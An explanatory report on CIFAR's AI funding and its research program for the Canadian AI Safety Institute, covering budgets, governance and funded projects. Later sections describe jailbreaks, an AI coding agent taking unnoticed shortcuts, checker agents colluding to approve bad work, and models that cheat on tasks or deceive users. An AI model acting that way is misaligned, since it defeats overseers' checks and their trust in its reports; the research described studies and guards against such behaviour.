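# CIFAR and AI safety: from funding neural networks to running Canada's AI safety research program

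## CIFAR's AI funding before the safety institute

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a Toronto charity founded in 1982 that funds long-running international research groups. In AI, it is best known for supporting a small group of scientists working on neural networks, starting in 2004, years before the technique became popular. In 2017 CIFAR took charge of Canada's national AI strategy and started a program on AI's effects on society. Since late 2024 it has also run the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a new federal body. People often describe this history as a move from making AI more capable to making it safe. Whether that description is accurate depends on what CIFAR funded before 2024 and what it has continued to fund since. Amounts are in Canadian dollars unless stated otherwise.

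CIFAR has no laboratories. Its researchers, called fellows, keep their university posts and join a program on one large question, usually with people from quite different fields. The federal department of innovation, science and economic development, ISED (2022), evaluated its own funding of CIFAR and reported that researchers join for five-year terms, during which CIFAR organizes and pays for their meetings and gives them some money for research and collaboration. The sums are small. A "catalyst" grant for a risky joint project was at most $50,000, and CIFAR made 161 of them, worth $7.7 million in total, in the five years to March 2021. Its core programs cost about $21 million a year, while Canada's three federal granting councils together had $3.6 billion a year.

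Fellows normally pay for their research with grants from other funders, while CIFAR connects them with other researchers. Of the 58 fellows at Canadian institutions who answered ISED's survey, 51 also had money from the granting councils. Asked what would have happened without CIFAR, 24% of respondents said their research would not have taken place, and 63% said it might have, but with some loss of scope, quality or timing. Recipients have an obvious reason to credit CIFAR, but these answers are consistent with a funder that mainly brings people together.

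### Learning in Machines & Brains

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, led this program from its start in 2004, when it was called Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun of New York University later co-directed it. The three shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the connections between layers of simple units, and a "deep" network has many layers. An earlier version of CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* page lists five selected papers, which give a fair idea of what the money was for. Two from 2006 presented ways to train deep networks one layer at a time, because training all the layers at once tended to fail. One from 2013 applied deep networks to speech recognition. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reviewed the field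 in *Nature* under the title "Deep Learning". This is capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, even if the fellows' deeper interest was in how any brain or machine learns.

According to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the charity renewed the program in 2025, for the fourth time, and its co-directors are now Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind. Bengio chairs the advisory committee, LeCun is an advisor and Hinton is a Distinguished Fellow. The fellows' current topics include neuroscience, new learning algorithms and memory architectures. In a smaller strand, fellows meet social scientists and policymakers to discuss privacy, accountability and transparency.

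According to ISED's figures, the program cost only about $5.5 million from 2016 to 2021, or about 7% of CIFAR's spending on its research programs.

### Capability, societal impact and safety

Research on societal impact studies how AI systems, largely as they are, affect people, markets and laws. AI safety research looks for harm that a system may do, measures it and tries to reduce it, often by changing the system. It includes work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers and users intend.

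A capability researcher working on the software that picks the next song on a streaming service wants it to predict a listener's taste more accurately. Someone who studies societal impact might ask what happens to the musicians it rarely picks. The software's makers reward it for listening time, so a safety researcher might test whether it has learned to exploit people's worst habits, and then look for a way to train it that avoids this.

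These kinds of work overlap, since a tool for seeing what goes on inside a network can serve all of them and many researchers do more than one. The distinction still matters when reading a budget, because a funder can spend years on the social effects of AI without paying anyone to work out how to keep a powerful system under control. CIFAR's spending roughly fit that pattern for most of its history.

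### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

In its 2017 budget, the federal government gave CIFAR $125 million for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy. The strategy was mainly about talent. Canada had trained or employed several of the field's pioneers and wanted to keep their students from leaving. Nearly all the money went through three institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. All three work closely with nearby universities and have a mandate to do research, train students and help companies use AI.

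The largest item, $86.5 million or 69% of the total, was for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. An institute nominates a researcher, CIFAR approves the choice, and the researcher receives five years of funding with few conditions. Chairs may spend it on students, a supplement to their own salary, minor equipment, and costs such as travel. ISED reviewed one institute's accounts for January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% of the money went to graduate students and 40% to salary supplements. CIFAR named the first 29 Chairs in 2018. By March 2021 there were 105, of whom 55 counted as recruits and 50 as researchers retained in Canada. Over about the same period, the number of students and postdoctoral researchers working under institute members nearly tripled, from 504 to 1,431.

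CIFAR lists drug discovery, autonomous vehicles, new materials and language processing among the Chairs' research areas. Much of this work is capability research, and much of the rest applies existing methods to practical problems.

CIFAR kept 7% of the strategy's money for administration, coordination and its program on AI and society. If that share applied to the full $125 million, it came to $8.75 million. The program on society therefore had at most about a tenth of what the Chairs had, and probably much less, because the money also covered administration and coordination.

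The government renewed the strategy in its 2021 budget with $443.8 million over ten years, including $162.2 million for academic talent, $40 million for computing power and $8.6 million for technical standards. Most of the rest was for getting AI into business. For this second phase, CIFAR (2022) planned to recruit more Chairs, focus on health and on energy and the environment, and create new programs for commercialization and computing. It also planned research to inform policy on the societal implications of AI, but did not give safety its own heading.

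### The AI & Society program

CIFAR's first program, in the early 1980s, was called AI, Robotics & Society. Stephen Toope, who became CIFAR's president in 2022, told the journalist Murad Hemmadi that he found it "really incredible" that the organization had begun there (Hemmadi (2022), *From Cambridge to CIFAR*). The name suggests that CIFAR was interested in the social side of AI before the technology took off, but it is weak evidence of how the program spent its money, and Toope was speaking as the organization's new head. Asked in the same interview about the national strategy's second phase, he talked about health, energy and the environment, and about drawing in communities that had missed out on AI.

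The modern AI & Society program began in 2017 as part of the national strategy. It was meant to develop thinking on the economic, ethical, political and legal implications of AI and share it with decision-makers. In practice, CIFAR paid for experts from different professions to meet for a few days and then write something officials could use.

According to CIFAR's *AI & Society Workshops*, the first international call for workshops closed in October 2018 with four successful applications, and each workshop brought together 20 to 25 experts. One team studied algorithms and children, and held separate meetings on global standards and on wearable devices and mental health. Another studied AI and democracy. A third, led by Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, asked how governments could regulate military AI by means other than traditional arms control, because the existing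 debate was almost entirely about autonomous weapons.

The work of the fourth team, Indigenous Protocol & AI, shows how the format worked from beginning to end. The team asked how to broaden the discussion of technology's role in society, and how Indigenous knowledge and culture could inform it. Its leaders were Jason Edward Lewis of Concordia University, Angie Abdilla of an Indigenous consultancy in Australia, ʻŌiwi Parker Jones of Oxford and Fox Harrell of MIT. The group met in Honolulu for two days in March 2019 and again for a week at the end of May. It started from Indigenous ways of making and keeping relationships with human and non-human kin, and asked what these could contribute to building an ethical relationship with AI. The team then published a position paper, intended as a starting place for people who want to design AI from an ethical position centred on Indigenous concerns.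 The team was trying to influence how people build AI systems, but its work differs from safety research in the sense above, which would examine a particular system to find out how it goes wrong.

CIFAR opened a second call in August 2018 with the French National Centre for Scientific Research and UK Research and Innovation, a British public funder. *Canada, France, UK launch research workshops exploring societal implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Farrow, 2019) announced the eight workshops that the partners chose after a three-month selection process. Each workshop could receive up to $50,000, and the total was $400,000. Every team had to produce a non-technical publication for policymakers and the public. The joint call cost less than a third of what Learning in Machines & Brains spent in 2019.

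CIFAR's later account of the same call lists six funded proposals instead of eight. None of the six is the workshop on future conflicts in the Arctic that the 2019 announcement mentioned, so at least one of the original eight probably never met. The pandemic may have contributed, since the last of the six, on health law, took place online in October 2020 and February 2021, well after the planned end date.

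The six covered medicine, health law, climate, cultural diversity, the effect of recommendation systems on music, film and books, and the fairness and privacy of algorithms. CIFAR used the word "safety" for the last, a two-day meeting in London in June 2019 led by Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute and two others. Participants discussed how companies could ethically and safely deploy the ordinary commercial algorithms of the day in consumer services.

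Besides the workshops, the program included the AI Futures Policy Labs, where public servants and others in policy met experts from other sectors to work through the opportunities and problems that the rapid deployment of AI was creating for them. CIFAR also published briefs from the workshops and two editions of *Building an AI World*, a survey of national AI strategies. By early 2020, 27 countries and the European Union had such a strategy, and another 18 were writing one. In September 2020, CIFAR and the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian aid funder, opened a call for Solution Networks. These are larger teams that have to design a solution to a problem and put it into practice, whereas a workshop could end with a report. The first network, which CIFAR announced in 2021, explored whether AI data platforms could improve the economic prospects of women who work in agriculture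 in India.

CIFAR later added AI Insights for Policymakers, an advice service with Mila that lets officials ask AI researchers questions directly. CIFAR also continues to hold meetings and publish reports on the effects of AI, according to its *AI & Society*.

### The federal evaluation

ISED's evaluation is the most detailed outside look at this work, though it was not fully independent because ISED also funded the work. ISED's audit branch conducted the evaluation, which covered April 2016 to March 2021. Staff reviewed documents and CIFAR's performance data, interviewed 31 people and wrote five case studies, including one on Learning in Machines & Brains. They also surveyed researchers and trainees, of whom 219 (30%) responded.

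The evaluators acknowledged that many of their interviewees either ran the programs or benefited from them, which may have made the answers too positive. They also noted that CIFAR's data came from its own researchers' reports and included double-counting and some implausibly high values.

The AI & Society work included 22 events, of which 12 were in Canada, eight abroad and two online. CIFAR also published 21 reports, largely about AI's impact on society. Each year, between 84% and 89% of the participants who gave feedback said an event had exposed them to new ideas. ISED concluded that the strategy had succeeded in spreading knowledge that supports responsible AI.

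That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Most people who travel to a workshop outside their own field will hear something new. For events in CIFAR's core programs, ISED had a more demanding measure, the share of attendees who planned to use what they had learned in their work (78% to 94%, depending on the year), but for AI & Society it gave only the weaker measure. The evaluators also did not trace any of the 21 reports to a change in a law or product. They did find that the Chairs had taken part in 118 international policy consultations, against a target of five that was probably set very low. On this evidence, the program was active and its participants liked it, but it is hard to tell how much effect it had.

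### The Chairs in 2026

The Chairs program has grown, although it is where one would expect to see cuts if CIFAR had moved from capability to safety. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 Chairs in May 2026 at a cost of $24 million. It lists 22 new Chairs and 20 renewals, which brought the total to 143.

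This used up the last of the $162.2 million from 2021, according to *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026). In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes had already asked the government for another $186 million to extend the program to 2036, warning that Canada would soon have no way to recruit more AI researchers.

The May list shows how mixed the program is. The renewed Chairs include David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who works on AI safety, and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. Clune had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that is trying to build self-improving AI and that investors valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round. His Chair supports his university research, not the company, but it would be odd to call a program that renews both researchers a safety program. Richard Sutton, one of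 the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), also had his Chair renewed. The new appointments included Blair Attard-Frost, a prominent voice in Canadian debates on AI policy. Capability research is therefore clearly a large part of the Chairs' total funding, but not all of it.

In June 2026 the government published a new national strategy, AI for All. It promised funding for roughly 70 more Chair appointments, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and $130 million to commercialize research from the three institutes (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The number of Chairs is planned to rise from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. Adding 70 to 143 would give more than 200, so presumably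 some of the new Chairs will replace people whose terms end. Toope's response, in CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), was mostly about the Chairs and the importance of long-term investment in talent, with one sentence on the safety program.

Six new Chairs followed that autumn. The business school HEC Montréal announced in October that one had gone to Eva Portelance, an assistant professor there (*Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance*, 2026). McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* describes the work of two more recipients, David Meger and AJung Moon. Meger teaches robots to learn and act on their own in forests, oceans and other unpredictable places. His lab is known for TD3, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Moon develops ways to check that a whole robotic system is safe before it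 is deployed. Aviation has long had such checks, which robotics mostly lacks.

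## How CIFAR runs the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute

CIFAR's safety program began as a small part of a federal AI spending package. On April 7, 2024, the government promised $2 billion for computing power and other infrastructure, $350 million to get more organizations using AI, and $50 million for AI safety, according to CIFAR's *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024). The safety money, about 2% of the total, was for a Canadian counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had expressed interest at the summit in setting one up, according to Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024).

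Champagne launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in Montréal on November 12, 2024. It is separate from the US government body with the same initials. CAISI studies the risks of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce them. Its initial budget was $50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). CIFAR's share is $27 million. In the federal register of grants, ISED's agreement with CIFAR runs from November 8, 2024 to March 31, 2029.

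That is about $6 million a year, more than five times the annual cost of Learning in Machines & Brains between 2016 and 2021. It is still small compared with the Chairs program, which spent nearly as much as the whole $27 million on a single round in May 2026.

The payment is a "contribution" under Canadian public finance rules, so CIFAR has to meet conditions and account for its spending. ISED expects the funding to lead to new knowledge, skills and infrastructure, collaboration between sectors, material that policymakers can use, trained researchers, and knowledge transfer. These are normal aims for a research program, but CIFAR could achieve all of them without making any AI system safer. It may therefore be as hard to show an effect in a future evaluation as it was in ISED's evaluation of the AI & Society program.

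### Who does what

CAISI is an office inside ISED that coordinates policy, works with safety institutes in other countries and oversees the research agenda. Two partners handle most of the research. The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. CIFAR funds "investigator-led" research, in which researchers propose the projects.

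For example, if the government was worried about fake videos of politicians, it could ask the NRC to build and test a detector. If a professor thought detectors mattered less than how fast people share such videos, they could apply to CIFAR for money to study that, even if no official had raised the question.

CAISI had started 13 government-directed projects by late 2025, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament. Their subjects included deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. CAISI also represents Canada in an international network of safety institutes, where it leads work on AI-generated content jointly with Australia. In joint tests of how models perform in different languages, it has covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

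Neither CAISI nor its partners can force an AI company to do anything. CAISI's role is to fund research and inform policy, so it has no regulatory authority, as Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have regulated AI in Canada, died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament.

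CAISI's mandate includes testing AI models, but at the launch officials had not yet decided which risks to test for, or whether to ask for access before a model's release. Britain's safety institute had trouble getting access even though eight major developers had agreed to let it check their models before release, according to Hemmadi. Voluntary testing also gives companies some influence over what the tests cover. Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Toronto AI company, told Hemmadi that startups would be more likely to take part if the tests focused on issues their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. CAISI has since made an agreement with Cohere as part of its work with industry on safety research and testing.

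### The Research Council

In December 2024 CIFAR appointed Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis as co-directors of its program (Brooks, 2024, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*). Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who studies the privacy and security of machine learning, including how to remove particular data from a system after training. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal who works on AI regulation, health care and human rights. They provide scientific leadership and chair the CAISI Research Council.

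CIFAR announced the other nine members on February 3, 2025. The table groups all 11 by organization, using the affiliations in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025).

| Organization | Council members |
|---|---|
| Mila | Catherine Régis (co-director); Reihaneh Rabbany, who studies online networks; Benjamin Prud'homme, vice-president of policy, safety and global affairs |
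| Vector Institute | Nicolas Papernot (co-director); Sheila McIlraith, whose recent work includes AI safety and alignment; Deval Pandya, vice-president of AI engineering |
| Amii | Geoffrey Rockwell, who studies the ethics of technology; Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, director of AI trust and safety |
| CIFAR | Elissa Strome, executive director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy |
| National Research Council | Joel Martin, chief digital research officer and chief science officer |
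| University of British Columbia | Mathias Lécuyer, who works on guarantees of robustness, privacy and security |

Eight of the 11 members come from the three National AI Institutes. Five hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so CIFAR was already funding them. No member works for an AI company or a civil society group, although CIFAR advertised three seats to active members of Canada's AI community from any discipline or sector. Applicants had to send a CV and a statement of at most 250 words. Members meet monthly by video and receive a small honorarium.

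It is not entirely clear whether the council advises or decides. CIFAR advertised the council's job as giving advice and guidance, but Brooks wrote that it would set priorities and "make funding decisions". CIFAR signed the agreement with the government and is accountable for the money, so presumably it formally makes the awards while the council largely decides who receives them.

### From call to award

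The program moved quickly at first. Nine days after naming the council, CIFAR had a call open for Catalyst Projects. Each project would typically get $100,000 for up to a year, and proposals were due on February 27, 2025. CIFAR announced ten winners on June 4 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Solution Networks were to receive up to $700,000 each over two or three years.

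In October 2025, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* set out the procedure in more detail for a second round of Catalyst Projects. This round was for sociotechnical research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it.

Suppose a historian at a Canadian university wants to study what AI developers could learn from how airlines came to report near misses. Aviation is one of the historical comparisons CIFAR suggested in the call. She is eligible because she has a faculty post in Canada and expertise in the social sciences or humanities. She may lead the project with one other person, and if she knows no computer scientists, CIFAR will try to introduce her to some.

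Applications open on October 3, and applicants have six weeks to write up to seven pages on their aims, methods, expected results and timetable. They can request up to $70,000 a year for two years for expenses such as students, staff, equipment and travel. Computing can make up to 20% of the project's cost. Applicants also have to explain how the project fits CAISI's priorities, which include AI-generated content, alignment, safer ways of developing AI, the real-world effects of complex systems, and the governance of risk.

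Council members and outside experts then evaluate the proposal. Potential impact on society counts for 35%, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' research record and the project's feasibility for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. Giving impact more than twice the weight of research record helps researchers who are new to AI safety. That makes sense for a program meant to enlarge the field, although reviewers will find impact harder to judge in advance than a list of publications.

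CIFAR expected to decide in January 2026 and to fund up to six projects, all starting before March 31. It announced the awards on March 28, which totaled over $1 million. Six projects at the maximum grant would have cost $840,000, so CIFAR evidently spent more than it had planned. If the historian is among the winners, she will have to report after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing. She will also present her findings to the council by video and attend the program's annual meeting.

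CIFAR awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). A further $1 million went to a British-led research fund, and CIFAR (2026) counted 16 projects after that round. Including the sociotechnical awards, the total was roughly $4.4 million by the end of March 2026. That is about 16% of the $27 million, even assuming the money for the British-led fund came from the same contribution. Almost a third of the agreement's term had passed by then.

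CIFAR is not necessarily slow to spend, because project awards are only part of the cost. Hemmadi reported that the $27 million also helps the three National AI Institutes hire staff scientists who work on safety.

### How independent the program is

Davidson calls the program "independent". In its October 2025 call, CIFAR described the program as "independently leading" Canadian research on AI safety, but the next sentence described it as a core component of the government's institute. Whether the program is independent depends on whether the word means independent of the government, of the AI industry or of the researchers it funds.

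The federal government funds the program and has considerable influence over its general direction. ISED's office oversees CAISI's research agenda, and applicants to CIFAR must show that they fit CAISI's priorities. The federal Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group also advises on those priorities, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026).

Sometimes the government is more directly involved. In July 2025 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced the $1 million for the British-led fund as part of a partnership between CAISI, CIFAR and the UK AI Security Institute (Government of Canada, 2025). The partners had therefore chosen alignment as the subject before any researcher applied.

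CIFAR seems to have much more freedom in choosing individual projects. ISED has no seat on the council, whose only federal official is the NRC's Joel Martin, and the evaluation criteria don't include agreement with government policy. According to Lowey, the program's work is also meant to be public and generally open source, which would make it harder to suppress an inconvenient result. The program's project selection is much like that of Canada's federal granting councils, which spend public money but leave the choice of projects mainly to researchers.

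Companies have no seats on the council either. Régis told Lowey that countries need to invest in independent public research because private spending on AI development is so much larger. She also said the program would choose questions relevant to industry and keep in touch with companies through the three National AI Institutes, which each have a team for this. This is a reasonable way to learn what companies are building. It could also steer the program away from questions companies would rather avoid, though none of this shows that a company has influenced an award.

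The program is least independent of the researchers it funds. Many grantees belong to the three institutes that hold eight of the council's 11 seats. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, leads one of the first ten projects, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions (Canadian Press, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, infonews.ca). Three council members, including a co-director, come from Mila. The institutes also take part as organizations. Davidson's highlights from 2025 include work by Mila and Vector, and Amii (2026) calls itself a "key partner" of the program.

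Some overlap is hard to avoid because many of Canada's leading AI researchers belong to one of the three institutes, and a council without any of them would know much less about the subject. Research funders usually deal with this by having members declare their conflicts and stay out of the related decisions. At NSERC, the federal granting council for science and engineering, committee members may apply to the established programs, but they must declare a conflict and withdraw from any discussion of their own application. They may not be the principal applicant on proposals that their own committee reviews outside those programs.

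The federal granting councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment, also share an agreement for reviewers, the Government of Canada's *Conflict of Interest and Confidentiality Agreement for Review Committee Members*. The agreement does not cover CIFAR.

CIFAR's October 2025 call has no rule of this kind. The eligibility criteria do not exclude council members, and the evaluation section does not require members to withdraw when a colleague's proposal comes up. CIFAR may well have an internal policy, since such rules are standard, and there is no evidence that any member favoured a colleague. But an applicant from a university with no link to the three institutes has to trust that the process is fair. CIFAR could easily fix this by publishing its rules and a list of who withdrew from which decisions.

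### The new money of 2026

In its AI for All strategy, the federal government promised CAISI $50 million on June 4, 2026, the same amount as the institute's original budget. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists the money under the first of six "pillars", protecting Canadians and their democracy. The money is for tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research, and transparently evaluating AI models.

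Nobody has said publicly whether CIFAR will get any of the $50 million. The strategy does not connect CIFAR with the money, and the Prime Minister mentioned CIFAR only in relation to the Chairs when announcing the strategy. Four days later, ISED described CIFAR's program and the NRC's projects in a briefing note and gave the new sum without dividing it between them. Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, called it a top-up for an existing program, which does not settle whether CIFAR will receive a share.

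If the government divided the money as it did in 2024, CIFAR would receive another $27 million. A smaller share seems more likely, because tracking risks and evaluating models are closer to the work of ISED and the NRC, and only technical research clearly matches what CIFAR funds. CAISI has also begun to publish practical advice. Its first blog post, in July 2026, covered what evaluators should disclose about their tests. Later that year it published guidance by researchers at the University of Toronto and Vector on keeping AI agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*.

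The government has since invested in AI safety outside CAISI. In September 2026 it put $150 million into LawZero, a Montréal non-profit founded by Bengio that is trying to build a new kind of AI model, and Germany added 100 million euros, according to Yoon (2026) in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*. Canada's investment in LawZero is more than five times its total contribution to CIFAR's safety program.

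## What the program has funded

CIFAR announced 24 safety projects in four rounds between June 2025 and March 2026. This count excludes the National Research Council's government-directed projects.

| Announced | Awards | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst Projects | $100,000 for one year | $1 million |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | $700,000 over two years | $1.4 million |
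| February 2026 | 4 projects under the British-led Alignment Project | $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year | $660,000 |
| March 2026 | 8 sociotechnical Catalyst Projects | up to $140,000 over two years | just over $1 million |

CIFAR has built its safety program largely by paying AI researchers it already supported to work on a new subject. Of the 24 teams, 17 included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. All ten of the first Catalyst teams had one, as did both Solution Networks and three of the four February projects. The March round was different because each team's lead had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, identified a Chair on only two of those eight teams.

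Two members of the program's council are among the recipients. Sheila McIlraith won one of the first ten grants, four months after CIFAR named her to the council. Mathias Lécuyer has since joined the Solution Network on courts, according to CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*. They may well have recused themselves from the relevant decisions, but CIFAR's award announcements don't mention it.

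### The Alignment Project

The February awards came through an outside fund, the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the eventual £27 million. This is the only part of CIFAR's safety program that AI developers also fund. However, Canada's contribution was reserved for Canadian research, according to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025).

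The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries, and that reviewers invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and chose 60 projects. The Canadian awards of $165,000 (roughly £90,000) are small compared with the fund's average of £450,000, which is £27 million divided among 60 projects.

Yoshua Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, and his non-profit, LawZero, received one of the 60 awards. LawZero is not one of the four recipients CIFAR lists, so other partners presumably paid for its award.

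### Money awarded and money spent

The four rounds add up to about $4.1 million, or 15% of the $27 million. CIFAR has also committed $340,000 to the Alignment Project, which brings the total to $4.4 million. The $340,000 would pay for a second year of two of the four projects at the current rate, but not all four. CIFAR's own share of the total is somewhat lower because the International Development Research Centre is paying part of the cost of one Solution Network.

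The amount researchers have spent is harder to determine. Davidson wrote in January 2026 that CIFAR had "deployed" $2.4 million in 2025, which is exactly the value of the first 12 awards. But the two Solution Networks had started only two months earlier and were to run for two years, so most of their $1.4 million must have been unspent. The federal register lists the value of the whole agreement, not CIFAR's spending under it.

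CIFAR may fund up to three more Solution Networks. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* describes a call with two streams, AI-generated content and AI safety in the Global South, and proposals due on April 21, 2026. If CIFAR gave three teams $700,000 each, the total would reach about $6.2 million, less than a quarter of the $27 million. As of July 2026, CIFAR's news page, *AI and Society*, listed no awards after the March round. Applications for Alignment Project grants are closed, and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

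### Which risks the projects address

The table sorts the projects by how the harm they address would come about. Misuse means someone deliberately uses or attacks an AI system to cause harm. Malfunction or loss of control means the system does something its makers or users did not intend. The last group covers harm that could occur even if the system worked as designed and nobody intended harm. The table lists a project that fits more than one group under its main aim. CIFAR has not published the size of each March award, so the table counts each as $125,000.

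| Risk | Projects | Number | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Foreign disinformation; false data in knowledge graphs; automated attacks on language models; fake evidence in court; fact-checking and AI literacy | 5 | $1.1 million (28%) |
| Malfunction or loss of control | Explanations of model output; image generators; alignment through debate; chemistry labs; testing of multimodal systems; AI-assisted coding; rules for agents; dialect bias; groups of agents; corrective training; rare failures; scaling laws; democratic alignment; social context; certification | 15 | $2.4 million (60%) |
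| Effects on society | Indigenous governance; repeated chats about politics; artificial empathy; persuasion in public consultations | 4 | $0.5 million (12%) |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The dialect bias project is under malfunction because the models wrongly treat harmless language as offensive, but it could also count as an effect on society. Moving it would raise the total for effects on society to $1.2 million and reduce the total for malfunction to $1.7 million.

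The middle group is also very broad. Only about six of its 15 projects are mainly about aligning AI systems or keeping autonomous ones under control: those led by Bengio, McIlraith, Gillian Hadfield, Zhijing Jin, Linglong Kong and Clemens Possnig. Together, these projects received about $750,000, less than a fifth of the total. Most of the others deal with errors and unreliability, which matter for safety but also matter to any company trying to sell a dependable product.

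### Rare failures

Bei Jiang, a statistician at Amii and the University of Alberta, studies failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find, including jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, and its developer tests it on 10,000 typical conversations. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%.

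If the developer finds no failures in 10,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate of one in a million. The developer would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and about 100 million to estimate the rate with a typical error of 10%. But if the model had ten million conversations a day with the public, about ten people would get the dangerous advice every day.

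Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields use for rare events, according to Amii (2026). One well-known tool is importance sampling, in which testers deliberately choose cases likely to fail and then correct for having chosen them. Suppose the chosen conversations were 10,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, and 1% of them failed. Then 10,000 tests would produce about 100 failures, and counting each as one ten-thousandth of a failure would give an estimated failure rate of one in a million. It is hard to know which conversations are risky and how common they are in normal use, and the estimate will leave out any kind of failure the testers don't think of.

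If the project succeeds, developers could compare two models that both pass every ordinary test, and regulators could set a maximum failure rate that someone can check.

### Guarantees, monitors and corrective training

Jin, of the Vector Institute and the University of Toronto, is looking for mathematical guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together without close supervision. The project uses game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others do.

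An agent that writes software might score one point for honest work and three for a shortcut that goes unnoticed, but lose five if a check catches the shortcut. If checks catch shortcuts with probability q, a shortcut scores 3(1 − q) − 5q, or 3 − 8q, points on average. Honest work is therefore guaranteed to score better on average if the developer's checks catch more than a quarter of shortcuts.

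The problem is harder when another AI agent does the checking. If the two agents share the points, both may score higher when the checker approves bad work, so a useful guarantee has to cover groups of agents as well as individual ones. The guarantee also depends on the agents behaving as the theory assumes, and a trained model may not act to maximize the score in the equations. Proofs about simplified agents will probably come well before guarantees about commercial ones.

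Bengio's Catalyst Project tries to make a model's output easier to check. It uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many possible answers, each with a probability proportional to its score. Suppose a model writes that an investment is safe. It might have relied on audited accounts, or it might have copied an advertisement. If the first explanation scores three times as high as the second, the network should produce it three times as often. Seeing the range of explanations could help people judge whether to trust the output. According to Brooks, Bengio eventually aims to build a "monitoring guardrail" for AI agents.

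Kong, also at Amii and the University of Alberta, is studying whether developers can rely on further training to fix a model that has started to cheat on its tasks or deceive its users. The project will develop statistical methods for correcting such a model with few examples while it is in use. A negative result would also be valuable, because developers would then know that they need more fundamental safeguards.

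### Disinformation and fake evidence

CIPHER ("Countering influence through pattern highlighting and evolving responses") is a tool for detecting foreign interference in politics. Matthew Taylor of Amii and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building it by combining AI that handles several kinds of media with the judgment of human experts. Once they have trained the system, they plan to distribute it through a global network of civil society groups.

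The experts are probably necessary because false alarms can outnumber correct flags when campaign posts are rare. Suppose one post in a thousand belongs to a foreign campaign, and a detector catches 90% of those posts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 posts, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. An organization that trusted every flag would mostly accuse ordinary people of spreading foreign propaganda. CIPHER's success will therefore depend on how many campaigns the system finds, and on how many false alarms the experts can remove and how quickly.

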